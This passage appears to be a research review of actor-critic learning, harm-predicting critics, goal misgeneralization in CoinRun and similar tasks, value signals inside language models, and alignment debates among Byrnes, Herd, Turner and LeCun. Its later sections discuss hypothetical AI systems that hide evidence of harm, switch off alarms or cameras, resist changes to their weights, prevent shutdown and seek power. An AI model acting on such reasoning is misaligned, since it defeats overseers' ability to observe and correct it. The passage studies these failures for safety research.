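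Estimates can also fail in situations unlike those the predictor learned from. Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward lost through errors in the fear model, and this bound shrinks as the model gets more training examples. But each change in the fear model changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the situations it meets. In an appendix, they account for this shift by adding a term to the bound. The term grows with the difference between the situations that the old and new policies lead to.

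In the Sidewalk agent, the policy and the fear memory process images with separate networks, so the agent may learn to avoid something other than what the examples were meant to show. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using their method in critical infrastructure, because a badly chosen threshold could make an agent take unexpected risks.

An agent's search for reward can turn small errors in a harm predictor into large ones. Suppose a hundred available actions each carry a 5 per cent risk, and the predictor's estimates vary around that figure. If the agent may take only actions with an estimated risk of at most 1 per cent, the predictor has underestimated the risk of every action it allows. Lowering the limit allows fewer actions, but they are the ones whose risk the predictor has underestimated most.

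## What trained critics and actors have been found to value

Engineers design safety critics to predict harm. But most artificial agents with a critic have only one, which predicts reward, and nobody chooses which features of the world will raise or lower its predictions. Researchers have to find that out after training, by examining the network or changing the agent's surroundings. Much of this work has used CoinRun, a simple video game.

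### Hazards that lower the critic's value

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The game generates its levels at random, so an agent trained on enough of them can't rely on memorised routes. The coin is the only reward, and hitting a hazard ends the level without a penalty.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent on the game with PPO for about two billion steps. At each step, the agent's network receives one small image and outputs the critic's value and the actor's probabilities for nine actions. Because the only reward is for reaching the coin and the discount factor is 0.999, the value is roughly the chance that the agent will reach the coin.

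The researchers traced the value to parts of one hidden layer by raising the layer's activity in steps from zero to its actual level and recording how much each part added to or subtracted from the value. Coins usually raised the value, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. The critic had therefore learned to predict harm without ever receiving a negative reward, because a hazard such as a buzzsaw makes the agent less likely to reach the coin.

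The critic's mistakes fit this reading. In one case, the network misidentified the agent's character, crouched against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step. In another, it misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

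Hilton and colleagues then edited the network's weights so that the later layers no longer received the feature that detected buzzsaws. They made a second version that was blind to enemies moving left. They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage it failed because of each hazard:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
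| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. The first edit made the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other skills intact. The second also raised collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. But the edited agent was not completely blind to buzzsaws, since the original agent did much worse than it when the buzzsaws were invisible. The network must have had another way to detect them.

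The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, so the edits removed the buzzsaw feature from both. They therefore do not show that the agent dodged buzzsaws because its critic gave them a low value. After training, the agent does not use the value to choose actions. To show that the critic's prediction had taught the actor to dodge, an experimenter would have to hide buzzsaws from the critic alone during training and see what the actor learned.

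The method also gave odd results. In one image, the buzzsaw feature lowered the value at one position and raised it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens when features occur together. Their example is coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view, the critic could add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its predictions would be equally good either way, as long as coins and walls appear together.

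### A critic that valued the wall and an actor that ran past it

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged hazards competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal in new conditions other than the one its training rewarded. They distinguished it from an ordinary failure of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

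They then examined the critic separately by comparing its values for 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A map of the pixels that most affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's learned preference for the wall, the agent would have stopped there or come back. But the actor had learned to move right, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going and passed through, leaving the states its critic rated highest.

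The actor and critic equations allow this mismatch. In training, moving right brought the agent closer to the end of the level, so the value usually rose and the TD error strengthened moving right. The level ended at the coin, so no error trained the actor to stop there. The mismatch appeared after training had ended. If training had continued with the permeable wall, the fall in value beyond the wall would have produced negative errors and weakened the actor's tendency to go through it.

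*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier account of the project, examines whether Hilton's agent had valued the coin itself. In it, jbkjr and Langosco report that, as measured by the 2020 tools, the coin contributed positively to the value in ordinary levels but generally not when it was somewhere else. Hilton replied that this comparison had two weaknesses. His agent had learned on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels were less familiar to it than the team had realised. The team had also used the new levels to choose which features to examine, which could have hidden a coin feature with a weaker effect.

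### Keys, chests and mazes

In another of Langosco's tasks, an agent explored a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so half the test keys were useless.

Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent detoured to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

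A critic could produce this result. When keys are scarce, each one makes a future reward more likely, so the value rises when the agent picks one up, and the positive error trains the actor to collect more. An accurate critic would stop assigning value to more keys once the agent had enough, but training did little to teach it that limit. This explanation is untested, because the researchers examined the critic only in CoinRun. A commenter on the 2021 post suggested that the agent might be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests, but it is harder to explain that way why the agent tried to reach keys in its inventory.

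Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Varied training helped less in a maze task. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and agents still relied on location when the cheese's position had varied within a small region near the corner during training.

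### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, replicated the basic CoinRun result. A standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding hazards. The researchers also show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. But agents may not ignore the coin entirely. In Langosco's experiments, even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level in training missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

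Armstrong's group also offered a remedy, a program that explored test levels without rewards, produced two candidate goals, and let a person choose between them. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not describe it in full, so outsiders cannot easily check how widely the method works.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reproduced the failure and asked whether the agent's network registered the coin at all. They trained a second program to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. Given the game's images, this program handed over control on 11.4 per cent of steps with a coin in view and never without one. Given only the activity near the end of the agent's network, it handed over control on 6.1 per cent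 of steps with a coin in view and 13.4 per cent without one, and tended to do so near ledges.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent did not represent the coin. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the second program made no use of coin information at that point in the network. Hilton's coin feature came from an earlier layer of a different agent, so a network might detect coins early and discard the information before it acts.

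The split between actor and critic also fits later evidence that the two benefit from representing different information, even when they learn from the same game. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each. With separate networks, the actor's internal activity carried more information about which action led from one moment to the next, while the critic's carried less about actions and more about how one moment predicts the next. The separated agents also outperformed agents with a shared network that had four times as many parameters.

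Other work has tested whether agents score low because they learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes where a mouse should find cheese but could learn to go to a corner instead. The researchers also scored the trained agents as if the corner were the goal. Agents that did badly at finding cheese did well at reaching the corner, so they had not simply lost their skill. This check matters because the original definition of goal misgeneralization is loose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but never say how low the reward must be.

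*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the broadest follow-up. The researchers used PPO to train 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. Most agents learned one goal and then a second. Each test maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first.

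The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, although nothing in training had taught them to do so. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents to some extent after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents' preference for that feature grew, and they developed less preference for the new shape than they otherwise would have. A learner that adds up its cues to predict reward would show the same pattern, because when a familiar cue already predicts the reward, little prediction error is left to drive learning about a new one.

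Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. But in one of Langosco's mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Evidently, which feature matters more depends on the details of the task and the network. Brown and Young measured only choices, so their scores describe the actors and don't show what the critics had learned.

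### Training language models with and without a critic

Many language models learn from rewards without a critic. Each model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as an action. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

In PPO-style training, a critic estimates the value of the unfinished answer as the model writes it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same resulting signal. Direct preference optimization, another common method, learns from pairs of better and worse answers and has no critic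 either. Some training systems include a reward model, which supplies the reward by scoring finished answers but does not predict it from partial ones.

Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of its answers to a question right. In one answer it makes a sound start, then a mistake, and ends up wrong. With an accurate critic and no discounting, the signals are:

| Part of the answer | Value afterwards | TD error with a critic | GRPO signal before scaling |
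|---|---|---|---|
| Sound start | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Mistake | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Training with the critic reinforces the sound start and mainly penalizes the mistake. GRPO discourages all three parts equally, so many other answers are needed to distinguish their effects. PPO usually combines each prediction error with later ones, which makes the difference smaller in practice.

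GRPO also handles penalties differently. Suppose two of four answers reveal a password and receive −1, while the other two receive 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the leaking answers a signal of −1 and the safe ones +1. This reinforces the safe answers even though their reward is 0. The rat's crossing in the shuttle box is reinforced in a similar way, but through comparison with a learned prediction instead of with worse answers.

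If the designer raises the penalty to −10, the signals are still −1 and +1, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. The size of a penalty matters only in relation to other rewards in the group, and a very large one can shrink the signal that separates a good answer from a mediocre one. Some variants drop the division for reasons like this. If all four answers reveal the password, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. With the original penalty of −1, a PPO critic that had predicted −0.4 would produce an overall error of −0.6, and training would discourage all four answers, though this effect would also disappear once the critic learned to predict the penalty.

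The leading companies disclose little about how they train their newest models, so it is unclear how common each approach is among them. Published research uses both. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model that learned a board game through GRPO, while *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes critics for language models that carry out research over many steps. One type of critic outputs a number directly. Another reads the same conversation as the actor, answers a question about how promising the research looks, and assigns probabilities to several possible values. In one version, both types learn to predict how much further the best result so far will improve. That quantity can't fall below 0, so these critics can predict a lack of progress but not damage.

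### Value-like signals inside language models

A trained language model writes its answers without a separate critic, so any prediction of good or bad outcomes must be in the model itself.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such predictions in Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. The model played a small text game with two choices in each round. The first, left or right, led to one of two places but earned nothing, and the second earned a reward. The model's weights did not change during the game, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best choices over 30 rounds. A program that learned from TD errors described its behaviour better than one that used only immediate rewards.

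The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted program's TD error. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, the model did significantly worse and its choices looked less like TD learning. Setting the feature least related to TD errors to zero did not make the model's behaviour less like TD learning.

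In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of simple learning programs on a grid where every square except the goal gave a penalty (−1). Removing four features that closely followed the TD error made its predictions clearly worse, while removing four unrelated features made little difference. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but it shows that the model can track another learner's penalties, not that it avoids penalties of its own.

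A third task had no rewards. Llama received a sequence of items from a hidden network of connections and had to predict the next one. Some of its features again followed a TD error, this time about which items would come up later. Removing one of these features cut its accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. A TD-like signal in a language model therefore need not relate to good and bad outcomes. The results come from one model, with a separate autoencoder for each task, and the researchers did not work out how the model computes these signals.

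Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for value estimates in models that solve maths problems. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer carried most of the useful information, and the researchers named these "value neurons". Predictions made before the model wrote anything were only modestly accurate. The probe ranked a question the model would answer correctly above one it would get wrong about 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent for a ranking based only on question length.

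One model normally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of maths problems. Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced this to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer, while removing the same number of random neurons barely changed it. Removing the value neurons hardly changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The value neurons overlap with unusually active neurons, so silencing them could disrupt the model whatever they represent. In one layer, removing neurons that a standard method had identified as important, without reference to reward, also cut accuracy to 48.2 per cent. A more specific test would raise or lower the value neurons' activity instead of silencing them. If the model uses these neurons as a forecast, it should abandon good approaches when the value is falsely low and persist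 with bad ones when it is falsely high.

The same researchers report "dopamine neurons", whose activity follows changes in the chance of a correct answer from one paragraph to the next. They measured this chance by having the model finish the answer many times from each point. They kept only the paragraphs where it changed by more than 30 percentage points, which makes the signal easier to find. They also used the probe to choose between four possible next steps, which raised average accuracy from 66.1 per cent with random choices to 72.3 per cent. The researchers' search program used the signal here, so the result does not show that the model uses it when it writes unaided.

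### Readable signals that do not control behaviour

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Several experiments from 2026 show how often this happens. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) examined how language models adjust to examples of sentence structure. The models' internal activity contained error signals that could have driven the adjustment. Changing those signals did not affect what the models wrote next, but changing a nearby signal for the structure that a verb usually takes did affect it.

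*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a readable signal for how uncertain a model is about its next token. Pushing this signal across a range of 0.93 units moved the model's actual uncertainty by no more than 0.06, but pushing a different signal, for how surprising recent text had been, changed that uncertainty by roughly the intended amount.

Learning from rewards can also change a model's internal activity without each change controlling its behaviour. In the board-game model from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, GRPO changed which features dominated the middle layers, but altering those features one at a time was not enough to change the model's moves. Information about the board became decisive only in later layers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a readable signal of how committed an agent is to its next action. The researchers could not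 reliably steer the action using that signal, but they warn against concluding that it has no effect, because they altered only some layers and directions and had no intervention known to work for comparison.

A successful intervention can also mislead, because adding a pattern to a model's activity may change its answer by favouring certain words at the output, without changing any estimate the model reasons from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The researchers trained models to apply a series of known operations and write down each result. They then changed the internal record of one result but not the written text. The models applied the next operation to the changed result, which shows they were computing from it. A value signal would pass a similar test if changing it altered several later decisions in the way a changed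 forecast should.

The effect was weak in the experiment closest to pain and avoidance. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines a language model's choices involving pain and pleasure. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity for pleasure and for pain, then added multiples of it to the model's activity while it chose between two options. Large multiples shifted its preference modestly and in a consistent direction, but small ones had almost no effect. The model's activity therefore distinguishes pain from pleasure, and this difference can influence a choice when amplified enough, but it is unknown whether it does so at its natural strength.

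## Arguments about how learned goals arise from a critic

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's goals come from its reward, its critic or its actor, partly because some have in mind a learner that acts on stored tendencies and others a learner that plans. A trained rat can keep crossing the shuttle box after its fear has gone, because its actor has stored the tendency to cross. A person can also plan by imagining an action, predicting that it will hurt and rejecting it without trying it.

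### Dropping a thought before acting

Steven Byrnes doubts that the brain adds up future rewards. He proposes a predictor circuit instead, and has built a theory of motivation on it. In the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023), he describes someone who thinks of opening a window. He argues that one brain signal, which he calls valence, determines what happens next. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and may lead the person to get up. If it is negative, another thought replaces it.

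In Byrnes's model, a "thought generator", roughly the cortex, combines an actor with a model of the world. Hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors" each learn to predict one thing from the current thought, such as a sweet taste, tears or pain. One of them predicts valence and corresponds to the critic. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem set the actual valence by accepting or overriding the critic's prediction.

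Suppose a man with a toothache thinks of phoning his dentist. The thought includes the drill, which he has learned to associate with pain. Byrnes holds that the values of a thought's parts roughly add up, so if the drill contributes −4 and a healthy tooth +3, the thought scores −1. The man starts thinking about lunch instead, and so avoids both the phone call and the thought of his tooth.

If he then remembers that he is going on holiday on Friday, the prospect of a week without toothache may add 2. The call now scores +1, and he picks up the phone. The score rose because he thought of another consequence, though the call would still lead to the same dentist and drill. This is why Byrnes says that preferences apply to thoughts and not directly to outcomes.

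According to the actor–critic equations, turning away from an unpleasant thought could become a habit. When the man switches from thinking about the dentist (−1) to thinking about lunch (0), the error is +1. If his actor selects thoughts as well as movements, it will switch sooner next time, much as the rat learns to leave the side with the light.

On this view, people mostly want what their learned value function scores highly. Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* traces these scores to innate drives such as hunger, and his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) extends this to compassion and justice. His main argument is that learning needs something to start from. A game-playing program that always receives a reward of 0 has no reason to prefer one result to another, so it won't begin to pursue justice either.

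Worry is an obvious problem for the theory. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may imagine an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, and these thoughts keep coming back even though they are very unpleasant. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which keeps a thought in mind much as it keeps a person aware of an itch. A commenter replied that brains evolved mainly to prevent bad things from happening, so worry should be central to the theory and not an exception. Byrnes's explanation fits both people who drop a painful thought and people who can't, so the theory needs a way to predict which will happen.

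Byrnes presents the model as his own view, and the direct evidence for it is limited. He cites recordings showing that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus represented one route and then the other. This suggests that animals consider options in turn, but it doesn't show that a low value makes them drop an option.

### Avoiding the evidence instead of the harm

People don't usually believe something just because they want it to be true. As Byrnes points out in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), they don't keep opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full of cash. Their model of the world learns from what they see, whether they like it or not. But they can choose where to look, whom to talk to and which arguments to read. If doubting a belief is unpleasant, and a good counter-argument is likely to cause doubt, the plan to read that argument also becomes unpleasant.

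The woman who cycles to work shows how this can happen even when the critic's values are accurate. A soaking scores −10, and without looking at the sky she has a one in ten chance of getting soaked, so setting off scores −1. Suppose one day in ten has a black cloud, and those days account for eight of every ten soakings. If she looks up, she can take the covered arcade on cloudy days. The arcade covers only most of the route, so she still has a one in ten chance of a soaking on those days. In a hundred rides she then gets soaked about once on the ten cloudy days and twice on the other ninety. That is three soakings instead of ten, so looking up scores −0.3 a ride on average.

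But suppose she imagines looking up and seeing a black cloud. That thought scores −8, the correct value for a black cloud. This seems much worse than the −1 for just setting off, so she doesn't look. Her mistake is to score one possible result of looking as if it were certain, so she avoids the bad news and gets wet more often.

Byrnes gives a similar explanation of why people seldom look for flaws in their own plans. Someone trying to open a coconut keeps the pleasant idea of an open coconut in mind while looking for a way to open it. An engineer looking for ways a new widget could fail has to keep the idea of failure in mind. That idea has negative value, which makes her want to stop. Organisations often give this job to a separate "red team", whose members want to find a failure.

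An artificial agent can also avoid evidence because its designer penalised the wrong thing. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a penalty whenever its camera shows a spill. Covering the camera prevents the penalty, so an accurate critic would give that action a high value. Better predictions would not solve this problem, although they would help the cyclist if she averaged over what she might see.

Byrnes expects future AI systems to reason in this self-serving way too, though he thinks it may not matter much. A commenter suggested that designers could make an AI score thoughts differently when it is looking for problems than when it is choosing a plan. Byrnes doubted that the two activities can be separated cleanly, because an agent has to decide how much time to spend on each. He thought learned habits, such as routinely asking how a plan could fail, would probably be good enough.

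### Reading and editing the critic

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who helped develop the 2020 version of the PVLV model, argues that human preferences may largely be the values of a critic. In his view, someone who values freedom has a critic that responds to their concept of freedom much as a rat's critic responds to a light that predicts food. He thinks the ability to give value to almost any concept is a large part of human intelligence, because it lets people work towards useful steps long before any reward arrives.

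Herd's evidence comes mostly from simpler cases. Money and social approval produce similar activity in the human striatum, and monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a water reward even when the monkeys can't use it to get more water. He acknowledges that no experiment has directly tested whether the same system values abstract ideas.

If Herd is right, a critic could help people control an AI system. He imagines prompting the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthening the connections from the active concepts to the critic. The system would then value plans that it expected to lead to human flourishing. This would be more direct than rewarding good behaviour and hoping that the system learned the right goal. He doesn't claim that it would solve the whole problem, since someone would still have to choose the right values and find the concepts that represent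 them, and the values could change later.

The effect of such an edit depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose the shuttle-box program also stores a value for the far compartment, and an engineer changes it from 0 to −2, so that the compartment is rated worse than the shock. A planner that compares −2 for crossing with −1 for staying will stay the next time the light comes on. A program that acts from stored preferences will still cross, and the habit will begin to weaken only through the error that follows the crossing.

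The edit may also wear off. With a learning rate of 0.5, two uneventful visits to the far compartment bring its value from −2 to −1 and then to −0.5. To preserve the edit, the engineer would have to change the reward or stop the critic from learning about that compartment.

Finding the right concept to edit could be harder still. In his 2026 overview, Byrnes warns against relying on people to understand what a brain-like AI has learned. Some of its knowledge might be as hard to describe as a charismatic salesperson's instincts. Even if people could understand each item, there might be millions of them, and the system would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to check what it had learned could lose out to a less careful competitor.

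Byrnes also describes a more limited tool that avoids some of these difficulties. Designers could give an agent a separate critic for each source of reward, such as curiosity or obedience to social norms. The critics' outputs would then show which source made a plan attractive, even if nobody understood the plan. If the agent planned with a weighted sum of these outputs, changing the weights would change its choices at once. But Byrnes accepts that an agent that cared about its current goals might try to stop people from changing the weights.

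### Heroin and imagined rewards

In the discussion of Herd's post, a commenter objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, yet he has no desire to take it. He argued that someone who looked only at his reward circuitry would therefore misjudge his values. He said that his avoidance of heroin results from everything he has learned and is stored in his actor, where his new desire would also be stored if he became addicted.

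Herd replied that the critic had trained the actor, so the critic still controlled the actor apart from errors of generalisation. He added that people also use the critic directly when they think ahead. Someone considering heroin may imagine withdrawal and a ruined life, and the critic gives those a very low value. If the person thinks only of the high, they may choose to take it. Herd thought addiction would change both the actor and the critic, probably the critic first.

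The objection works against equating preferences with whatever would produce a large reward, but it is weaker against Herd's claim, which is about learned values. Suppose a first dose of heroin would produce a reward of +10. Before that dose, a critic that learns only from experience gives heroin a value of 0. Trying it would produce a prediction error of +10, but the person has no learned desire to try it.

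Byrnes makes the same distinction with cocaine. He knows it would produce intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved because he has never taken it. He thinks the brain's predictors learn much more from direct experience than from hearsay. But hearsay can have some effect, since a placebo instruction could change how much pain people expected in experiments by Jepma's group. A planner can also avoid a harm it has never experienced if it understands that the harm would prevent something it values.

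Herd himself raises another worry about a critic that can value any concept. If thinking about freedom produces a reward, a person could imagine freedom instead of trying to gain it. Researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed from exhaustion.

Herd answered that a critic can learn when a cue doesn't lead to reward. Rats can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light is also on, and people might similarly learn that daydreams, unlike plans, don't lead to reward. A commenter doubted that this would work for abstract ideas and wanted the critic tied more firmly to survival and social motives. Herd replied that real rewards have to be stronger than imagined ones, since daydreaming about meat doesn't relieve hunger.

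The TD equations also offer some protection. If imagining a feast raises the predicted value from 0 to +5, the error is +5. When the daydream ends, the value falls back to 0 and the error is −5. Ignoring discounting, the two errors cancel out. Potential-based shaping rewards cancel in the same way when a cyclist rides towards a goal and back. Daydreaming would produce a net reward only if the brain registered the rise more strongly than the fall, or treated the prediction itself as a reward. The first is a real concern if dopamine signals positive errors better than negative ones.

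### Reward as a cause of goals

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent will not usually have reward as its goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward arrives while the robot is dealing with rubbish, so training strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no reason to press it unless it already values button presses.

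This fits the actor's equations, in which rewards and penalties change the preferences but are not used to choose an action. A robot punished for hitting walls may learn to turn away from large grey surfaces without learning to minimise a penalty or even to avoid collisions in general.

Turner's argument does not apply to planning programs that learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest predicted total, because their designers have made predicted reward the goal. Even without such planning, a robot that presses the button by accident will get a reward, and training will strengthen pressing. The Sidewalk agent that compared single images similarly learned to walk into danger, because this ended the episode and stopped its penalties. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that understands the button before pressing it.

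Byrnes agrees that an agent judges plans by its current learned values, even if it knows that another plan would bring more reward. He thinks this creates a dilemma for designers. With too little training, the agent's values may have little to do with what the reward was meant to teach, but with too much, the agent may come to value the reward signal itself. He warns that an agent that values the reward signal could still be dangerous, because it might predict that people would shut it down and try to stop them.

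### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the critic a direct part in planning in a design for intelligent machines that he published in 2022. He describes outcomes in terms of cost, so a higher number is worse. A fixed module, the intrinsic cost, does the work of innate drives such as pain and hunger. A trainable critic learns from past experience to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later. The actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts the results, and the actor revises the series to reduce the total:

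cost of an imagined situation = intrinsic cost + critic's prediction of later intrinsic cost

Suppose a household robot is low on power, and a flat battery has an intrinsic cost of 10. If the robot vacuums the hall first, its world model predicts no flat battery in the next minute, so the intrinsic cost is 0. But the critic has learned that such a low charge often leads to a flat battery, and it adds 6. If the robot recharges first, the delay has an intrinsic cost of 1 and the critic adds 0. The robot recharges first, even though the harm would come after the minute that its world model covers.

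LeCun argues that this design would make machines controllable, because the fixed cost limits which goals the rest of the system can learn. Designers could include costs that make a machine behave with kindness and empathy. He has also argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate.

Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to safe AI, but only if someone solves the hard problem of how to write the intrinsic cost, which LeCun leaves open. No sensor can detect kindness the way one can detect a flat battery. Suppose designers train a network to recognise happy, grateful people, then freeze it and use it as the cost. An AI might strap people to beds and give them endless heroin, because the network would output a very low cost if they became delirious and kept thanking the AI.

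The AI might not pursue this plan, for the same reason that Byrnes does not pursue cocaine. Its critic may have learned nothing about heroin drips, so the plan might not seem attractive. This protection is weak because the AI could later discover that the plan has a low cost. Even if the cost function is well written, the critic could also learn values that its designers never intended.

A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's interpretation of a scene, not raw images. Byrnes thought this would make the problem harder. People would have to label examples without knowing how the AI was interpreting them. Those interpretations would also change as the world model learned, while the cost stayed fixed. The commenter proposed extra networks to translate the interpretations into text, and a world model that learned slowly enough for people to keep up. *H-JEPA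 might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes further changes to LeCun's design in response to Byrnes.

Another commenter described how a fixed cost could lead an AI to avoid evidence of harm. If seeing people suffer had a high cost, the AI could arrange for the suffering to happen out of its sight and for nobody to report it. The harm would continue even though the cost module was working as designed.

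Byrnes also disagrees with LeCun about dominance, arguing that an AI can seek power without having a drive for it. An AI that cares about the distant future has a reason to gain resources and avoid interference, because both would help it achieve almost anything it wanted. LeCun's machine, which chooses actions to reduce future costs, could have such a reason if it planned far enough ahead.

### Where the disagreements could be tested

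Much of the dispute depends on whether the critic is used only during training or also during planning. Herd's proposal needs a critic that scores plans, as in LeCun's design. An agent trained with PPO normally chooses actions without using its critic, so editing the critic after training would not change its behavior. Researchers could test whether an unfamiliar agent uses its critic to choose actions by turning off learning, changing one of the critic's values and seeing whether the agent's choices change. Rats probably use both methods of choosing, as the revaluation tests suggested.

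The same agent may also switch from planning to habit. LeCun's design includes a faster policy that learns to copy the planner's actions. Once this policy has learned to recharge at low power, it could keep doing so after an engineer changed the penalty for a flat battery. A change that worked early in training might therefore have little effect later.

In answering the heroin objection, Herd assumes that an actor mostly inherits its critic's values. But the CoinRun agents ran through the end wall, leaving the places their critic rated highest, which suggests that an actor may not inherit those values. Herd could count this as an error of generalisation, but safety would then depend on how large and common such errors are. To measure them, researchers could give an agent choices between situations it had never met in training and compare its choices with the critic's rankings. Agreement in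 familiar situations would be little evidence of shared values, because the critic trained the actor there.

These tests are less informative about language models that have no critic. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating text written by people, so their tendency to follow instructions sensibly tells us little about agents that learn mainly from reward. Many language models now also learn from rewards, so the distinction is one of degree.

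A critic may also learn to predict the usual signs of harm instead of the harm itself. Suppose a robot's critic adds up the values of its cues and has learned that an alarm predicts a fire, worth −1. Later, smoke always appears with the alarm. Because the alarm already predicts the full −1, there is no prediction error, and the critic learns nothing about smoke. The robot will then treat smoke as harmless in a building without an alarm. If it can switch an alarm off, doing so will raise the predicted value from −1 to 0 even though the fire is still burning.

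Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", since the first good predictor keeps the credit. Brains appear to have some protection against crediting the wrong sign. Rats readily learn that a sound predicts a shock or that a taste predicts nausea, but they have trouble learning that a sound predicts nausea or that a taste predicts a shock. They can also connect nausea with something they tasted hours earlier, despite everything they have experienced since. An artificial critic has no such bias unless its designers supply one or its training separates the signs from the harm. A test should also separate them, for example by presenting smoke without an alarm and an alarm without a fire.

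### Predicted harm and felt pain

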